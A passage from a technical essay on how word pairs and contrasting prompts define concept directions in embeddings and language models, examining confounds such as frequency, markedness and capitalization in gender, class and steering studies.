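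"Casa" and "música" are spelled the same in Spanish and Portuguese, so each has one token and one vector, and the difference vector for each pair is zero. Such pairs shorten the mean difference vector but do not change its direction. Only words with different spellings contribute to a Spanish/Portuguese direction, which will therefore emphasize regular spelling contrasts such as Spanish -ción and Portuguese -ção, even though much of the vocabulary is nearly the same.

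## Exchanging one gender or status pair for another

In a widely used set of word2vec vectors, "surgeon" scores as male with the pair she/he and as female with woman/man. The two pairs should agree if the words in each differed only in sex. One explanation is that the words also differ in ways unrelated to gender, for instance because "man" has meanings that "he" lacks. Another is that gender is several properties, such as biological sex, family role and social stereotype, and each pair reflects a different mixture of them.

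If pairs disagree, their difference vectors contain something besides the concept they share. But exchanging pairs cannot reveal a confound that all of them share, such as the female word being the rarer one in every pair.

### Markedness and connotation

"Man" can refer to people of either sex, as in "all men are mortal", but "woman" cannot. Linguists therefore call "man" the unmarked term and "woman" the marked term. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) cite earlier work on gender in language that makes the same point about actor/actress. They add that "man" is also a verb ("man the station") and an exclamation ("oh man!").

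Two words can differ in connotation even when neither is a general term. A master may be an expert, an owner or a teacher, while a mistress is now usually a married man's lover. A bachelor and a spinster are both unmarried, but only "spinster" suggests that nobody wanted to marry the person. "Lord" and "lady" are both titles, but "lord" is also a name for God and "lady" a polite word for any woman. Averaging over many pairs would dilute the religious sense of "lord", but not a connotation that recurs across pairs. Sexual connotations may recur in this way, since Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research that found many more English words that sexualize women than men.

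Markedness could affect a gender direction as follows. Let g be the sex vector, and let k be a component of words that writers use mainly when someone's sex seems worth mentioning. If "woman" contains g/2 + k and "man" contains −g/2, their difference is g + k. The adjective "male" contains −g/2 + k, because people rarely write "male" unless sex matters. If g and k are at right angles, its score along the difference vector is

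$$(g+k)\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}g+k\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}|g|^2+|k|^2$$

The score is positive, meaning female, if k is more than about 0.71 times as long as g. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find "male" on the female side of their gender direction, though not as far along as "female". They suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may cause this, and note that "male nurse" is several times as frequent as "female nurse". Markedness fits this result well, but rarity could also explain it, since "male" is rarer than "man" and most of the female words in their pairs are rarer than the male ones.

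Men also seem to be the default in writing about people in general. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) compared the contexts in which words appear across more than 630 billion words of English text. In three studies and three replications, they found that the concept of a person was closer to the concept of a man than to that of a woman. A detector built from woman/man may therefore give a "male" reading for a text about people of no particular sex.

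When "person" is closer to "man" than to "woman", the cause could be a real bias in how people write or the general sense of "man", meaning a human of either sex. Pairs such as mother/father and aunt/uncle can help tell these apart, because "father" and "uncle" never mean a parent or relative of either sex. If "person" is still closer to the male words in these pairs, the general sense of "man" is not the main cause.

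### Ten pairs and one principal component

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their gender direction from ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself), two of relatives (mother/father and daughter/son) and one of first names (Mary/John). The other four are woman/man, girl/boy, gal/guy and female/male. The researchers subtracted each pair's midpoint from both words and took the first principal component of the results. This is the direction g of length one that maximizes

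$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(g\cdot d_i)^2$$

where d_i is the difference vector of pair i. When they rescaled the difference vectors to length one, the first component explained most of the variation and every other component explained far less. For ten random vectors, the shares declined gradually.

One component can dominate even when the difference vectors are not close to parallel. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.5 among the same ten difference vectors. If every two vectors had exactly that cosine, the first component would explain (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation, and the other nine would explain 5% each. Each difference vector would still be 42 degrees from the gender direction.

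Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the vectors are not parallel. Different pairs carry different biases, some words have additional meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it), and word counts in any finite text are partly random.

The occupation scores were based on she/he alone, since both words are frequent and have few other meanings. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those from GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so they are not just noise from one training run. However, a confound such as word frequency could be similar in both collections of text. The scores correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with people's ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are.

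### How often the scores change

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They compared four measures of gender bias, two of which are identical when there is only one pair:

- The projection measure rescales all word vectors to length one and takes the dot product of the profession with the pair's difference vector.
- RIPA (relational inner product association) keeps the original word vectors and rescales only the difference vector.
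- The neighborhood measure finds the profession's 100 nearest neighbors in a list of gender-neutral words, then subtracts the share that score male from the share that score female.

They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the ten pairs agreed on whether a profession was male or female. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also counted how often exchanging one pair for another changed a score by at least one standard deviation, based on the scores of 48,088 common words.

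| Measure | Agreement on male or female (kappa) | Exchanges that changed the score by one standard deviation or more |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighborhood | 0.29 | 71% |

With the projection measure and RIPA, all ten pairs gave the same gender for only about a quarter of the professions. This is about what one should expect from difference vectors with a cosine of 0.5, which are 60 degrees apart. For a word vector in a random direction, two such pairs disagree with a probability of 60/180, or one third, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.33. All ten agree with a probability of 2/11, or 18%. For the professions, both kappa and the share with full agreement were slightly higher.

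The changes in size are harder to explain. Two unrelated, normally distributed scores would differ by more than one standard deviation only 48% of the time. So either professions must vary more than ordinary words do, perhaps because many are strongly gendered, or some pairs must shift the whole list toward male or female. A shift is plausible for gal/guy, since casual words rarely occur near formal job titles.

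The similarity of two difference vectors is also a poor guide to whether one pair can replace another. Earlier work gave man/woman and king/queen as an example of pairs with roughly the same difference vector. Exchanging one for the other reversed the gender association of 91 professions (28%), as measured by RIPA.

Even a single pair can produce different results depending on the lengths of its word vectors. The projection measure and RIPA can disagree about a profession's gender only because the projection measure rescales the two words' vectors before subtracting them. The two measures agreed almost perfectly for female/male (0.96) but less closely for woman/man (0.64). Vector length depends partly on word frequency, so this is probably one way frequency affects the scores.

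### Capital letters and human judgments

Zhang and colleagues also exchanged pairs for their own capitalized forms, such as she/he for She/He. Capitalization does not change the gender of a pronoun, yet average agreement on the professions was only 0.42 with the projection measure. For gal/guy and Gal/Guy it was 0.03, almost the level of chance. "Guy" is also a man's name and "Gal" an Israeli first name, which may explain the low agreement for that pair, but not the agreement of only 0.56 between woman/man and Woman/Man.

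The form of the word being scored matters too. With she/he, the projection measure labeled "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female. Across the ten pairs, average agreement between a profession and its plural was 0.46.

Both groups of researchers also compared the pairs with human judgments. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then checked how often each word was closer to the correct member of a pair. Zhang and colleagues used 58 trait words from a 1974 inventory of sex roles, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", and 26 animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster". The last three columns of the table show kappa for the projection measure.

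| Pair | Correct for words gendered by definition | Correct for stereotypes | Agreement on traits | Agreement on animals | Agreement with capitalized pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 92% | 89% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| her/his | 84% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| woman/man | 90% | 83% | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Mary/John | 75% | 87% | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| herself/himself | 93% | 89% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
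| daughter/son | 93% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| mother/father | 91% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| gal/guy | 85% | 85% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| girl/boy | 90% | 86% | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| female/male | 84% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

All ten pairs do well on words that people readily name as male or female. Their results differ more on traits, where mother/father does best and daughter/son, the best pair for stereotypes, is close to chance. People associate traits such as compassion with mothers, so this result supports the idea that gender has several components. But the list has only 58 words, so an error of about 0.13 in either direction is normal, and the best of ten pairs may lead partly by chance. The differences for animals are even weaker evidence, because the gap between 0.54 and 0.23 amounts to four names out of 26.

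The animal names suggest a good test for markedness. "Lion" is the general term and "lioness" the marked one, but for cattle and ducks people often use the female name, "cow" or "duck", for the whole species, so "bull" and "drake" are marked. A direction that contains markedness should classify "lioness" correctly and tend to misclassify "bull" as female. Zhang and colleagues report this error for woman/man with the neighborhood measure. One word is weak evidence, but anyone could repeat the test, separating the marked male names from the marked female ones.

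### Lists of seed words

Researchers who measure bias call the words that define a direction "seeds". In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which reused earlier lists. Most of the female lists they compared consist of pronouns, family terms and words such as "woman", but one includes "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". A researcher who used that list to measure occupational stereotypes would be assuming some of the stereotypes they meant to measure.

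They then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews in some genres portray women more negatively than reviews in others. They trained word2vec on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, and measured how close six female lists were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, wrote their own code for the experiment and also found large differences among the female lists. But this test exaggerates the problem for word pairs because it uses only female words. Subtracting a similar male list would cancel much of what the two lists share, such as references to relatives.

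In another experiment, Antoniak and Mimno used Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs on eleven weeks of *New York Times* articles from 2016. The words at the female end of the resulting direction included "herself", "she" and "pregnant". Those at the male end included "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "Syndergaard", the name of a New York Mets pitcher. The articles evidently contained a lot of baseball coverage, in which "he" and "his" are far more common than "she" and "her".

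This result weakens the argument that counterfactual pairs keep out correlated concepts. The meanings of "he" and "she" have nothing to do with baseball, but in these articles the two words differed in how often they appeared near baseball terms. That difference, though a finding for someone studying how the newspaper writes about men, is a confound in a direction meant to represent sex alone.

Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled the partners, which produces pairs such as woman/son. Shuffling the gender pairs removed the dominant principal component. For the social class pairs, however, the first component explained more variation after shuffling. Van der Togt and colleagues replicated the work and also found exceptions in which shuffled pairs did better.

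Shuffling has no effect on a plain mean of difference vectors. If a_i and b_i are the first and second words of pair i, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i)=\bar b-\bar a$$

whichever words are partners. The mean depends only on whether the two lists are balanced as a whole. "Spinster" can therefore go without a male word that matches its connotation, as long as the male list contains equally unflattering words. The partners do matter for a principal component and for the leave-one-out test, both of which use the individual difference vectors.

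Some lists can measure the wrong concept. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 study by João Sedoc and Lyle Ungar, who used context-dependent word vectors like those in language models. Names and pronouns gave different directions, and sometimes the direction represented age instead of gender. Names could easily have this effect if the women's names in a list were popular in a different generation from the men's.

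### Wealth, status and refinement

Social class has no equivalent of the pair she/he, so researchers have to rely on many imperfect pairs. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019; preprint 2018), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans used pairs from five thesauri to study class in American books. They checked their directions against a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 words, such as "opera" and "plumber", on a scale from working class to upper class.

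Directions built from a single affluence pair correlated with the ratings at about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.53 for the direction built from all 42 pairs. Pairing the rich words with the poor words at random made the results only slightly worse, as one would expect if the balance of the lists matters more than which words are paired. The gender direction correlated with ratings of masculinity at 0.76 in the same vectors and at 0.88 in vectors trained on Google News.

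Many of the affluence pairs, such as plush/threadbare and sumptuous/plain, describe goods rather than people. This may affect the article's finding that affluence leaned slightly feminine throughout the twentieth century. "Perfume", "jewels" and "gems" were among the nouns that scored highest on affluence in the 1900s. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute this to upper-class women's historical role in displaying wealth. They may be right, but using so many pairs about luxury goods would raise the score of "perfume" in any case. Comparing a direction from pairs about people, such as affluent/destitute, with one from pairs about goods would show how much the choice of pairs contributes to the feminine lean.

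The lists may also affect how the dimensions of class relate to one another. Kozlowski and colleagues separated affluence from status (esteemed/lowly), education, cultivation (refined/unrefined), morality and employment (owner/worker). Education, cultivation and morality were consistently close together and nearly at right angles to employment. But eight of the nine education pairs, most of the cultivation pairs and about a third of the morality pairs consist of a word and its negation, such as educated/uneducated, while none of the employment pairs do. Negated words tend to be rarer than the words they come from, and here they nearly always express disapproval, so rarity and disapproval could both make the education, cultivation and morality directions more similar. Repeating the comparison without the negated pairs would be a simple way to check this.

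The preprint argues that frequency is not a problem because a word's position changes only if people use it differently. Valentini and colleagues' shuffled-text experiments contradict this, and so does their finding that changing the frequency of "poor" alters the scores computed with the pair rich/poor.

Capitalization also mattered for race. The race direction correlated with people's ratings at only 0.27 in the vectors trained on lower-case text from books, compared with 0.75 in the Google News vectors. Kozlowski and colleagues offer several explanations, including that black/white without capitals picks up color associations unrelated to race, and that lower-casing reduced the number of usable pairs.

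### Contaminated pairs or several kinds of gender

The capitalization results favor contamination as the main reason gender scores are unstable. Under either explanation, she/he and She/He should contain the same mixture of sex, family role and stereotype. Yet replacing a pair with its capitalized form disrupted the scores about as much as replacing it with a different pair (average agreement was 0.42 and 0.45, respectively). Differences in usage and noise in the vectors can therefore produce this much instability even if the pairs don't capture different kinds of gender. Capitalized words are rarer and often occur in names and headlines, so their vectors may be unusually noisy, which makes the comparison somewhat less decisive.

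The single dominant component among the ten pairs supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the list is short and mixes different kinds of pairs. If family role were a separate component, probably only mother/father and daughter/son would share it, and two pairs out of ten cannot produce a large second component. A better list would have at least ten pairs of each kind, including relatives, pronouns, titles and general words for adults and children. If gender has several components, pairs of the same kind should agree with one another much better than with the rest, even after matching for frequency and formality. Each kind should also best predict a different set of human judgments, as mother/father may do for traits.

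If confounds contaminate the pairs, disagreements between them should instead depend on measurable properties of the words. For instance, pairs with similar frequency gaps should agree, and changing only a word's frequency should change the scores. Valentini and colleagues confirmed the second prediction in retraining experiments that made "he" rarer.

Similar comparisons are possible in current language models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used ten pairs of opposites to build a direction for each of 32 contrasts, such as soft/hard and beautiful/ugly, in two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. To get a vector for a word, they averaged the model's internal states over prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, a method that also works for words of several tokens. In the Llama models, the positions of 360 words along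 these directions correlated with people's ratings on every contrast, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

The overlaps between directions also largely matched the correlations between people's ratings. If people who rated a word as beautiful also tended to rate it as soft, the beautiful/ugly direction had a positive cosine with the soft/hard direction. An overlap between two concept directions may therefore reflect an association that people share rather than a confound, and the human ratings provide an estimate of how large that association should be. An overlap well beyond this estimate would be better evidence of contamination, although the word pairs could share the same associations as the ratings.

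Kozlowski and Boutyline always averaged all ten pairs, so their results do not show whether different pairs for the same contrast would give similar directions. Splitting each list in half and comparing the directions from the two halves would test this. For gender, one half could contain only words for relatives and the other only titles such as lord/lady, and random splits of the combined list would serve as the baseline.

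## Steering experiments with known confounds

Researchers can measure how much a confound affects what a model writes if they know the confound, either because they planted it in the data or because they can identify and remove it. Disagreement between gender pairs doesn't measure this effect. Three studies from 2026 measure it with steering vectors made from prompts or stories instead of word pairs.

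### From word pairs to contrasting prompts

Word pairs define a direction among the vectors of output tokens, while steering changes the vector of the text so far. Park and colleagues therefore give a separate definition for pairs of texts, such as one that starts with "He is the monarch of England" and one that starts with "She is". If λ₀ and λ₁ are the vectors of the two texts, the pair has to satisfy

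$$P(W{=}1\mid\lambda_1) > P(W{=}1\mid\lambda_0), \qquad P(Z\mid W,\lambda_1) = P(Z\mid W,\lambda_0)$$

for every concept Z that can vary independently of the intended concept W. For example, if the next word refers to a woman, it should be as likely to be French after the first text as after the second. Park and colleagues note that such pairs are hard to find, so they made their steering vectors from word pairs.

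A common method uses prompt pairs without checking the condition on Z. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, give the usual formula:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_n^{+} - h_n^{-}\big)$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal states for the same question followed by two answers. One answer shows a behavior, such as flattering the user, and the other doesn't. The formula is the same mean difference used for word pairs, but with internal states in place of unembedding vectors, so it also keeps any confound that most pairs share.

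Prompts aren't restricted to a single token, and a language model can write thousands of them. But two prompts can also differ in topic, length, format and style. The softmax rule applies only to the last layer, so researchers who steer at a middle layer can't calculate a confound's effect on the output and have to measure it.

Wang and colleagues used 50 prompt pairs per behavior and found that over 93.6% of the features in their steering vectors were irrelevant to the behavior. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder and had GPT-4o-mini judge each one from a short description. This figure probably overstates the contamination, because they counted every feature that was even slightly more active on the positive side. With so few pairs, many irrelevant features will meet that criterion by chance, and more pairs would average them out.

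### A planted topic

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a systematic confound. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as "words related to fishing activities". They sorted the instructions in the data into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. If most of the fishing examples answered questions about cooking, for instance, a fishing vector could also push the model toward cooking.

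The simplest vector in the comparison was the average state for the concept minus the average state over all concepts. This differs slightly from the usual mean difference, which subtracts the average of a single comparison group. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

| Steering vector | Natural mix of topics | 90% from one topic |
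|---|---|---|
| Concept average minus overall average | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Same, with the known topic direction removed | not reported | 0.583 |
| Same, with the projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 |

The skewed data reduced the simple vector's score by 46%, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. At that cosine, the topic component is 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector, compared with 0.4 times for the confound in the earlier worked example. Removing the topic direction restored the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop. The natural mix scored slightly lower, at 0.565. It may have contained some topic contamination too, which might explain the small excess, but with ten concepts the difference could easily be noise.

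A 90% skew is extreme. If each topic's natural share is 20%, the planted excess is 70 percentage points. An excess of 10 points would shift the average one-seventh as far, which would reduce the cosine with the topic direction from 0.85 to about 0.22. The experiment therefore shows how a confound can ruin a steering vector but provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary datasets.

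### How the projection finds the topic

The projection that Xenos and colleagues propose uses no topic labels. Instead, it compares how the model's states vary for the target concept and for the other concepts. Let h be a state after subtracting the overall average. For each direction u of length one, the method computes

$$\text{score}(u) = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{target}}\,(u\cdot h)^2 \;-\; r\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{others}}\,(u\cdot h)^2$$

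where r determines how strongly to penalize variation in the other concepts. It then keeps the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score, which it finds in one step as the leading eigenvectors of a matrix, and removes the rest of the steering vector. A topic direction gets a low score if the texts for the other concepts cover many topics, because their states then vary a lot along it.

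Whether this works can depend on the choice of r. In the following example, the concept and the topic lie along two of the candidate directions. The numbers are invented, but as in the experiment, the target's average lies 1.6 times as far along the topic as along the concept.

| Direction | Mean square, target | Mean square, others | Score with r = 1 | Score with r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
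| Topic | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |

With r = 1, the topic scores nearly as high as the concept and would probably be kept, but with r = 3 it falls to the bottom of the ranking. In their main experiments, Xenos and colleagues chose k and r for each concept by testing which values steered best. The method requires these tests and labeled examples of other concepts, but no topic labels.

In the skewed dataset, the projection reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and recovered most of the lost score. It also improved steering on ordinary data. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the AxBench score was 0.84 with the projection and 0.48 with the usual mean difference. The projection also removes random error, so this gain doesn't prove that ordinary vectors contain confounds. Asking the model to include the concept worked better still, with a score of 1.03.

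The projection can't remove a confound that varies only in the target's data. If we used it on word pairs, it might remove frequency from a male/female direction, because words in other lists also differ in frequency. It would probably keep the suffix -ess, which hardly occurs in the other lists. It could also remove part of the intended concept if related concepts share that part. This may be why performance peaked with 20 comparison concepts and declined with 50.

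Subtracting the average of many concepts has another drawback. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that if most of the other emotions in a set are negative, a vector for "calm" will mainly represent the difference between positive and negative feeling. They avoid this by pairing each concept with a specific opposite, such as calm with anxiety.

### A preference for one answer

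A confound can also come from the answers the model gives. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which almost never recognized contradictions. They gave it a premise and a second statement, and asked whether the premise implied the statement ("entailment") or ruled it out ("contradiction"). The model correctly answered that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice". But it also answered "entailment" when the premise was "Alice is married to Bob" and the statement was "Alice is married to Alice". It missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set.

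Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector by subtracting the model's average state when it answered wrongly from its average state when it answered correctly. They describe the two groups inconsistently, but the results suggest that each consisted of 100 questions whose correct answer was "contradiction". The model answered one group correctly with examples in the prompt and the other incorrectly without them. All the correct answers were therefore "contradiction" and all the wrong ones "entailment". The vector could represent better reasoning, a preference for the word "contradiction" or the presence of examples in the prompt.

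When they added the vector only on contradiction questions, the model answered all of them correctly. This looks like a complete repair, but a preference for "contradiction" would give the same result. To tell the two apart, Yuan and Vlachos propose a test called cross-rule transfer:

1. Find related questions that the unsteered model answers correctly at least 95% of the time and that use the same answer labels.
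2. Add the vector on all of these questions.
3. Check whether accuracy falls, and whether the new errors are mostly the label that the vector was meant to promote.

On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". A vector that improved reasoning should not have changed these answers. The result was similar on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, where accuracy fell to 35.4% on questions the model had handled well.

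The timing of the intervention gives even clearer evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only during the reasoning corrected none of the errors, while adding it only at the label corrected all of them. The vector thus seems to act on the choice of the final word. If one added it at the last layer, and if each label were a single token, the softmax rule would give the change in the log odds of "contradiction" over "entailment" as

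$$\alpha\, v\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{contradiction})-\gamma(\text{entailment})\big)$$

where α is the steering strength. The expression in brackets is the difference vector of a word pair. A vector built from whole prompts may therefore do little more than one built from the two answer words. Yuan and Vlachos steered three layers before the end and did not measure the cosine between their vector and this difference, which would be a direct check.

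The paper does compare the vector with adding a constant to the label's score. The two methods had identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because any method that makes the model answer "contradiction" every time will have the same accuracy. On one of these benchmarks, accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, even though every answer had changed.

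Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but they also report 100% accuracy for strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and 68% for the strength of 1.5 used in the test. A preference for one label could produce both results. Suppose "entailment" scores higher than "contradiction" by about 6 on true entailments and by about 2 on contradictions. Reducing this gap by 4 would make every answer correct, while reducing it by 8 would make every answer "contradiction". A vector that contains only a label preference could therefore pass cross-rule transfer at a moderate strength, so passing is weak evidence that there is no confound, although failing is good evidence of one.

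Randomly shuffling the successes and failures still produced a vector that turned every answer into "contradiction". A random split rarely divides the two labels evenly, and rescaling the difference to a fixed length magnifies even a small imbalance. With another shuffle, the vector might have pushed toward "entailment" instead.

### Distinctive words in matched stories

Scherbakov and colleagues worked with much broader concepts. They had two language models write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 contrasts, such as admitting an error versus hiding it. The two stories in a pair share their setup, characters, genre and language, and differ only in which side of the contrast they express. For each contrast, the concept direction is the average internal state for one side minus the average for the other.

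Even such closely matched stories use different words. "Sorry" occurs in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. To measure how well words alone separate the two sides, Scherbakov and colleagues represented each story by its weighted counts of words and two-word phrases, subtracted one side's average from the other's, and scored new stories along the resulting direction. For the median contrast, a randomly chosen story from the first side outscored one from the second 98.6% of the time. Removing common words like "the" barely changed this rate. When they shuffled the labels in some of the contrasts, the rate was 48% to 50%, so the method doesn't find a difference where none exists.

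The two sides of nearly all these contrasts therefore differ systematically in vocabulary. To test how much the concept directions depend on this difference, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten contrasts and replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". They then recomputed the directions in Qwen3-8B. As a control, they replaced 60 other words. The table shows five of the ten contrasts. Separation by words was measured after removing common function words.

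| Concept | Cosine with original, distinctive words replaced | Cosine with original, other words replaced | Separation by words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For eight of the ten contrasts, the cosine was between 0.94 and 0.98, so the direction turned by 11 to 20 degrees. Only "utilitarian push" changed a lot, by about 39 degrees. Directions for contrasts that words separate perfectly were about as stable as the one for self-preservation, which words separate poorly. An easily detected difference in vocabulary therefore doesn't necessarily dominate a direction.

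The experiment is less convincing as evidence that the directions don't depend on vocabulary. A story about admitting an error can still contain "regret" and "my fault" after "sorry" and "apologize" are replaced. Scherbakov and colleagues do not report how well the remaining words separated the stories. If they still separated them almost perfectly, the experiment only rules out dependence on the few dozen replaced words. Some of these words are also part of the concept, since people normally apologize when they admit an error.

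Two other results suggest that vocabulary plays some part. Directions computed from separate samples of stories agreed better when the two sides used more different words, with rank correlations of about 0.6 across contrasts. This is what one would expect if shared differences in wording made the difference vectors more consistent, although sharper contrasts may also simply produce more distinctive words. And when the researchers steered Qwen3-8B with 20 of the directions, the share of each concept's 20 most typical words in the output rose with the steering strength:

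| Steering strength | Share of typical words | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.87% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

The score combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 made the typical words much more frequent but hardly improved the score, so more frequent typical words do not necessarily mean better steering.

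Changing the model that wrote the stories had a larger effect than most of the word replacements. When Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories for a contrast into random halves, the two resulting directions had a median cosine of at least 0.994. When they split the stories by the model that wrote them, the median cosine was about 0.87. Random error can't explain a gap this large, so each model's stories must add a systematic component to the direction. If these components are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the shared direction, each is about 0.39 times as long as the shared direction, which is almost exactly the size of the confound in the earlier worked example. A direction from one model's stories still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, so a classification test would not have revealed the difference.

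Language had a much smaller effect, despite being easy to detect. In Qwen3-8B, the difference vectors of Mandarin story pairs were clearly distinguishable from those of the other four languages for most contrasts. But the average Mandarin difference vector deviated from the others by only 9% to 12% of the length of the concept direction. Since Mandarin made up a fifth of the stories, it changed the overall average by about 2%.

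### From "king" to "queen"

In their steering test, Park and colleagues also checked for a known confound, capitalization. They used six unfinished texts for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Arthur was a legendary". They added three steering vectors in turn and tracked the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king". The male/female vector raised the odds of "queen" and left those of "King" about the same. The lower/upper case vector raised only the odds of "King", and the French/Spanish vector changed neither. This is good evidence that the male/female vector contains little capitalization, at least for these words.

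When the male/female vector was added after "Long live the", "lady" entered the five most probable tokens at half the maximum strength, and "woman" and "women" entered at three-quarters. "Long live the woman" is an odd phrase, so the vector seems to raise the probability of words for women in general, not only the female counterpart of "king". None of these words ends in -ess, so the suffix can't explain why they became more probable.

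These results fit a gender direction, but a direction that also contained a confound could produce them. If the female words in the word pairs share another property, such as markedness, "lady" and "woman" probably have it as well, and they would become more likely for both reasons. The list of likely tokens is also a poor test for the suffix, because "princess" is not a single token in LLaMA-2.

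The king/queen result may also look stronger than it would for a new pair. If king/queen was one of the 11 pairs used to build the vector, the average contains one-eleventh of that pair's difference vector, including everything peculiar to it. In the earlier worked example, the expected inner product between a pair's difference vector and the average is 1.16 if the average leaves the pair out and 1.98 (1.16 + 9/11) if it includes the pair. Steering would then change the log odds of "queen" over "king" about 1.7 times as much as the log odds for a similar pair outside the list. Building the vector from the other ten pairs would remove this advantage.

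One could also adapt the topic experiment by subtracting the frequent/infrequent direction from the male/female vector and steering again. If "queen" and "lady" rose as much as before, frequency would not explain the rise. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, because the frequent/infrequent pairs may also differ in intensity.

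## Control comparisons with random, mismatched and nuisance-only pairs

A control comparison repeats a measurement on word pairs that lack one property of the real pairs. If the result stays the same, the missing property did not cause it. Random word pairs are the weakest control for concept directions because they rule out little more than chance. Mismatched pairs such as France/London still match a country with a capital, but the capital belongs to a different country. Showing that a particular confound is in the direction requires nuisance-only pairs, which differ in the suspected confound while the concept stays fixed.

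### Random pairs

In the LLaMA-2 experiment, real pairs beat random ones for 26 of the 27 concepts. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar examined how much a result like this proves in *Analogies minus analogy test*, using word2vec vectors and the BATS relations. Their offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the difference vectors in a list of N pairs:

$$\text{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

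Pairs of random words scored 0.000, so a list will beat this baseline if its pairs share almost any property. Replacing only the first word of each true pair with a random one gives pairs like window/Paris. For the encyclopedic relations, such as capitals and animal sounds, these half-random pairs scored 0.204, slightly more than the 0.198 of the true pairs. If city names lie close together, subtracting arbitrary words from them gives difference vectors that all point toward cities.

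The choice of random baseline can also change a conclusion. *Concepts Whisper* reports that in all 17 models tested, concept directions computed from internal states lie mostly along axes where the unembedding vectors vary little. This result used a direction spread evenly over the axes as the baseline. But random vectors also lean toward low-variance axes by this measure, and concept directions leaned more strongly than they did in only 13 of the 17 models.

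### Mismatched pairs

Fournier and colleagues built mismatched pairs either by shuffling the partners within a relation or by taking the first words from one relation and the second words from another, which could pair countries with animal sounds. The table shows the offset concentration of each kind of list.

| Pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
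| Partners shuffled within the relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Two relations of the same type mixed | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Two relations of different types mixed | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |

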